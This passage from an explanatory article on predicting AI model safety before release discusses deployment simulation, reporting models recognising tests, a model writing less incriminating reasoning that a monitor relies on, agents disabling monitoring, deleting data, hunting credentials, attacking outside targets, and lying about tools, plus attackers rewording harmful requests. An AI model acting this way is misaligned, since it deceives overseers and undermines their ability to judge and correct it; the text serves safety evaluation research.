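All of these forecasts assume that people will ask the new model roughly what they asked the old one. This assumption seems to hold well enough for everyday use. When Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This result is encouraging for outside auditors, who can't see OpenAI's private conversations.

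The mix of conversations still changes. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts a model's instructions after release. When OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5, it warned that the estimates reflected one point in time. Using the most recent conversations should help with gradual changes, but not if a new model can do something that users could not ask the old one to do.

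Attackers make forecasting harder because they choose queries that work on the model. Angell and colleagues had one model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A forecast that treats queries as random draws would count the more effective wording as one query among many, but an attacker who finds it will use it every time and may publish it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study attackers who adapt.

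### When a model recognises the test

A forecast from tests can also fail because the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Replaying real conversations reduces this danger, since a model can't adjust its behaviour to a test that it can't distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests, but judged only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones to be tests.

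Agents are harder to simulate because they search files, run programs and send messages, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the tools' responses. In a first version, a judge who saw a real and a simulated record side by side mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

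The simulation was less convincing for a later model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models. The judge mistook Astra's simulated records for real ones 42.6% of the time.

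OpenAI answers that Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. This is a sensible check, but it works only if the models write down their suspicions. The same system card reports that Astra can control its written reasoning much better than Sol, and that its reasoning contains less incriminating information. Since the monitor relies on that reasoning to judge misbehaviour, some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may have come from Astra writing less, though nobody knows how much.

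Even if a model suspects a test in only 5% of conversations, those could include many of the conversations where it is most likely to misbehave. In the discussion under a forum post also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant explains that models tend to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures are also a frequent cause of misaligned behaviour.

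A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. The test overstates the danger if Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, but the institute could not yet tell whether it does. Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41% to 51% of its samples, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

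### Harm that builds up over many replies

In Deployment Simulation, the grader judges only one reply per conversation, though an agent's reply can include hundreds of actions. In early experiments, simulating several turns of conversation did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT.

Judging each reply separately might be a bigger problem for severe harms. Someone planning an attack could ask for each piece of it in a separate conversation, and every reply would look harmless. A user with delusions may get worse over months of replies that are each only slightly too agreeable. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to longer conversations by having a model play the user, but they have not tried it, and the forecast would then depend on how realistic the simulated user was.

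### Which safety arguments these forecasts support

Deployment Simulation is best suited to a claim that some common misbehaviour will stay below a stated rate. OpenAI forecast 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 63.4. If a safety case had set the limit at 150, the forecast would have been accurate enough to support it, even after being multiplied by 3.6 as a safety margin. With a limit of 50, the case would have failed because the real rate was higher, although the forecast was off by less than a factor of two.

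The method also suits an argument that a new model will be no worse than the one it replaces, if the developer simulates both. It can also catch new kinds of misbehaviour if they are common enough. The researchers calculated that their search of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations should have revealed any that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the evidence for that is one past success, with calculator hacking.

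Deployment Simulation provides little evidence about whether a model is incapable of some harm, because ordinary users seldom use everything a model can do. It also can't show that safeguards will stop a determined attacker.

A fall in common misbehaviour doesn't show that rare, severe misbehaviour has also fallen. Even the rates of common kinds can change in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools tripled while needless requests for confirmation fell by more than half. Astra had fewer severe flags than Sol overall, but the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

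Rare harms may also have causes that don't occur in ordinary conversations. Replaying a million everyday chats would not have reproduced the misconfigured tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. As in Hausman's argument about the used car, a long and accurate record on ordinary roads doesn't show what will happen on a mountain pass.

OpenAI tested Astra on 54,218 tasks and saw no behaviour at its highest severity level, where an action is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the earlier rule for failure-free records, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a million such tasks from OpenAI's staff would produce about 55 cases.

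OpenAI describes the method as a complement to red-teaming and targeted analysis of rare risks, not a replacement. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to provoke misbehaviour, then adjusting the estimate to account for the oversampling. They add that even this won't work if the danger comes from a new ability that old conversations don't bring out.

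Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast after release. The developer would track the highest probability of a harmful reply among real queries and estimate how much longer it could keep the model available at low risk. This would largely solve the problem of changing users, because the data would come from the people using the model now. The forecasts would give useful warning if the worst queries become more dangerous gradually as use grows. But if an attacker suddenly finds a wording that works one time in five, the developer may get no warning before the model gives a harmful reply.
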